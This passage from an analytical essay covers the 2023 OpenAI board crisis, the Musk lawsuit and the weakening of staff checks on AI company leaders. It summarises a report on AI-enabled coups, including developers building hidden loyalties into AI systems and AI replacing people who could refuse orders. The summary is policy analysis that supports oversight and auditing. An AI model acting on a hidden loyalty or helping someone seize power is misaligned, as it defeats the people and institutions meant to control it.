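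The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the firing had resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the company's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. Altman then rejoined the board.

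In a podcast interview that May, Toner gave some examples that the original announcement had left out. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told members he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner had voted to remove Altman, so she had a reason to defend that decision.

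### What Musk's lawsuit added

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it about $38 million. He later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted the court to dismiss both men, dismantle the for-profit company and order OpenAI and Microsoft to give as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

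Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, after a three-week trial. The jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. Its role was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether his complaint was justified, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the allegations about Altman's honesty.

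In an October 2025 deposition for the lawsuit, Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors before the firing. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on secondhand accounts.

At the trial, several former colleagues testified that Altman could be manipulative or misleading, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty, and presented a 2022 memo in which Murati criticized his leadership. The jury also saw documents about Altman's investments in companies that worked with OpenAI, which raised questions about conflicts of interest. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest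 and trustworthy businessperson."

The trial embarrassed others besides Altman. Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority, but his journal contained notes about how to make a billion dollars for himself. Other evidence described Musk calling a young safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting, according to Local News Matters. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* reports that Altman testified that Musk had wanted complete control of OpenAI.

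All this evidence should be treated with caution because lawyers chose it to damage the other side. The eight critical witnesses are a small share of the hundreds of people Altman has worked with, and nobody has searched the files and questioned the former colleagues of other chief executives in the same way. Still, the testimony shows that some people who had worked closely with him shared the directors' distrust.

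### Two ways to read the 2023 crisis

One reading is that a coalition overrode the board's check on Altman's candor. A board cannot supervise a chief executive who misleads it, so directors who believe he has misled them have a strong reason to remove him. Most employees who signed the letter had not seen the board's evidence and could not judge whether the accusation was true, but they knew that the company might collapse and that their shares might become worthless. Three of the four directors who voted against Altman lost their seats, which could discourage later directors from doing the same.

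The other reading is that the coalition corrected a poor decision. The directors removed Altman as head of a company with hundreds of employees. They did not warn the employees, hear his side or publicly explain what he had done. Their case depended heavily on a memo whose author later acknowledged that it relied on secondhand evidence. Many of the employees had worked under Altman for years and wanted him back. On this view, they refused to cooperate with a bad use of power, as members of a coalition should.

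The two readings are partly compatible, because the directors could have been right about Altman's candor and still handled the firing badly. The evidence that they handled it badly is stronger, because their lack of preparation is well documented, while much of the evidence about his candor comes from people who were in conflict with him.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether employees thought Altman was honest. Murati signed the letter even though she had supplied evidence against him. Employees also signed knowing that hundreds of colleagues had, so the 700 signatures were not independent judgments. The crisis was the closest that any head of a frontier AI company has come to a public vote of confidence, but employees were choosing between a company led by Altman and possibly no company.

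### No public test results, and no diagnosis from a distance

No validated personality test scores appear to be public for Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Hassabis or Liang. Researchers could calculate unobtrusive measures for some of them, but these can be badly wrong about an individual. For example, Zuckerberg's salary of $1 a year would lower his score on Chatterjee and Hambrick's narcissism index.

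Psychiatrists in the United States also have an ethical rule, known as the Goldwater rule, against diagnosing public figures they have not examined. It is named after Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. The magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether he was psychologically fit to be president. Of the roughly 2,400 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and some offered diagnoses even though they had never met him. Goldwater sued for libel and won.

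The American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater Rule in 1973. It allows members to discuss psychiatric issues in general, but not to give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. The rule protects public figures from false labels that are hard to disprove, and protects patients' trust that psychiatrists will not talk about them in public. It binds only the association's members, so a journalist may still call a founder a psychopath, but the journalist has no better evidence than a psychiatrist who has not examined the founder.

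Some psychologists think the Goldwater Rule goes too far. Joshua Miller, Donald Lynam and Scott Lilienfeld, who led the study of presidents' fearless dominance, argued in a 2018 article that an interview is not always necessary and that public records can sometimes reveal more. Their argument is strongest for people with a long, varied and independent record, such as dead presidents whose letters are in archives. It is weaker for a living executive whose public record is mostly product announcements, friendly interviews and documents from his opponents' lawyers.

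These executives' actions are easier to establish than their personalities. Amodei's rejection of the merger is documented, for instance, but his reason could have been that he did not want more power, distrusted OpenAI's board, or thought Anthropic would do better alone.

### AI in place of people who could refuse

The OpenAI board lost in 2023 because the company could not operate without its staff. The employees' threat to leave would have mattered much less if AI systems could have done their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to political power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and other people who can refuse orders. A leader whose AI systems could replace those people would no longer need their consent.

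The report summarised in *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways in which AI could help someone seize power. Companies and governments could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the person in charge rather than to the law. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems, which an army or government might then use without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, develop weapons and break into computer networks. The summary lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

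A plot that needs many collaborators is hard to carry out even if most of them are willing. Suppose a plot requires everyone involved to keep it secret, and each person has a 5% chance of refusing to take part or warning others. If they decide independently, a plot with 100 participants has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. With ten participants, the chance is about 60%. AI could therefore make a plot much easier without replacing everyone involved.

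The essay *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that the hacking abilities of one of Anthropic's models will probably spread to competitors' models and eventually to open ones, and that a much smaller coalition could then cause targeted political disruption. But causing disruption is easier than taking and keeping power. Today, a group that shuts down a country's computer networks would still need people to get courts, soldiers and officials to obey it.

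AI is doing a growing share of the developers' own research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate. At OpenAI, AI agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security.

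These figures show a rapid change, but they do not measure how easily a leader could do without his staff. If AI did 90% of a laboratory's work and the other 10% required 50 people, those people could still stop the work by refusing to do their share. They would also know a great deal about what the company was doing. Their restraint on the leader would weaken as the staff shrank, because it is easier to choose 50 loyal people than 1,000, but it would largely disappear only when he could replace the last of them.

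Employees' refusals have sometimes changed what AI companies do. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze footage from military drones, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025. The protest worked because Google needed skilled employees who could easily find other jobs. A similar protest would have less effect at a company that could replace those employees with software.

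AI could also add a check on illegal orders, if developers train their systems to refuse them and nobody can secretly remove that training. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about this. When software does work that soldiers or analysts would otherwise do, the company that sets its limits gains some of their ability to refuse. That could restrain a government, but it also gives a few executives power that many people used to share.

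### Better leaders or better institutions

If so much depends on a few people, institutions could screen them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* describes Althaus and Baumann's suggestion that institutions could make "non-malevolence" a condition of having influence over powerful new technologies. This would require a test that a clever and highly motivated person could not cheat, and no existing personality test has been shown to meet that standard. Someone would also need the authority to test people such as Musk or Zuckerberg and act on the results.

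Institutions can restrain a chief executive, but they depend on the people who run them. OpenAI's board had the formal power to remove Altman but could not make its decision last, and Anthropic's trust will restrain the company only if the trustees are willing to use their power. Many people would still say that institutions matter more than character. A ruthless chief executive can do only limited harm if others can see what he is doing and stop him, and overconfidence can lead even a kind one to cause a disaster. Institutions also do not require anyone to judge personality.

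Shielding a leader from outside pressure can protect a bad decision as easily as a good one. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make it easier for him to keep that promise against shareholders' wishes, but they would also help the founders ignore shareholders who thought the company was being reckless.

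In 2026, several companies promised more outside scrutiny. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that slowing development by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as Moran reports. Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a non-binding White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

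An evaluator inside a company can see things that directors would otherwise learn only from the chief executive. If evaluators can publish their findings, they can also help employees, investors and officials act together, because each will know that the others have seen the same warning. But a company can go ahead with a release over the objections of an evaluator who has no power to stop it, and an evaluator whom the company can dismiss has a reason to keep quiet.

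The new commitments also cover only part of what Davidson and his colleagues recommend. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without checking whether its models have hidden loyalties. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to audit their systems for such loyalties and to share their most capable models with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, so that no single developer could disable or misuse all of those systems.
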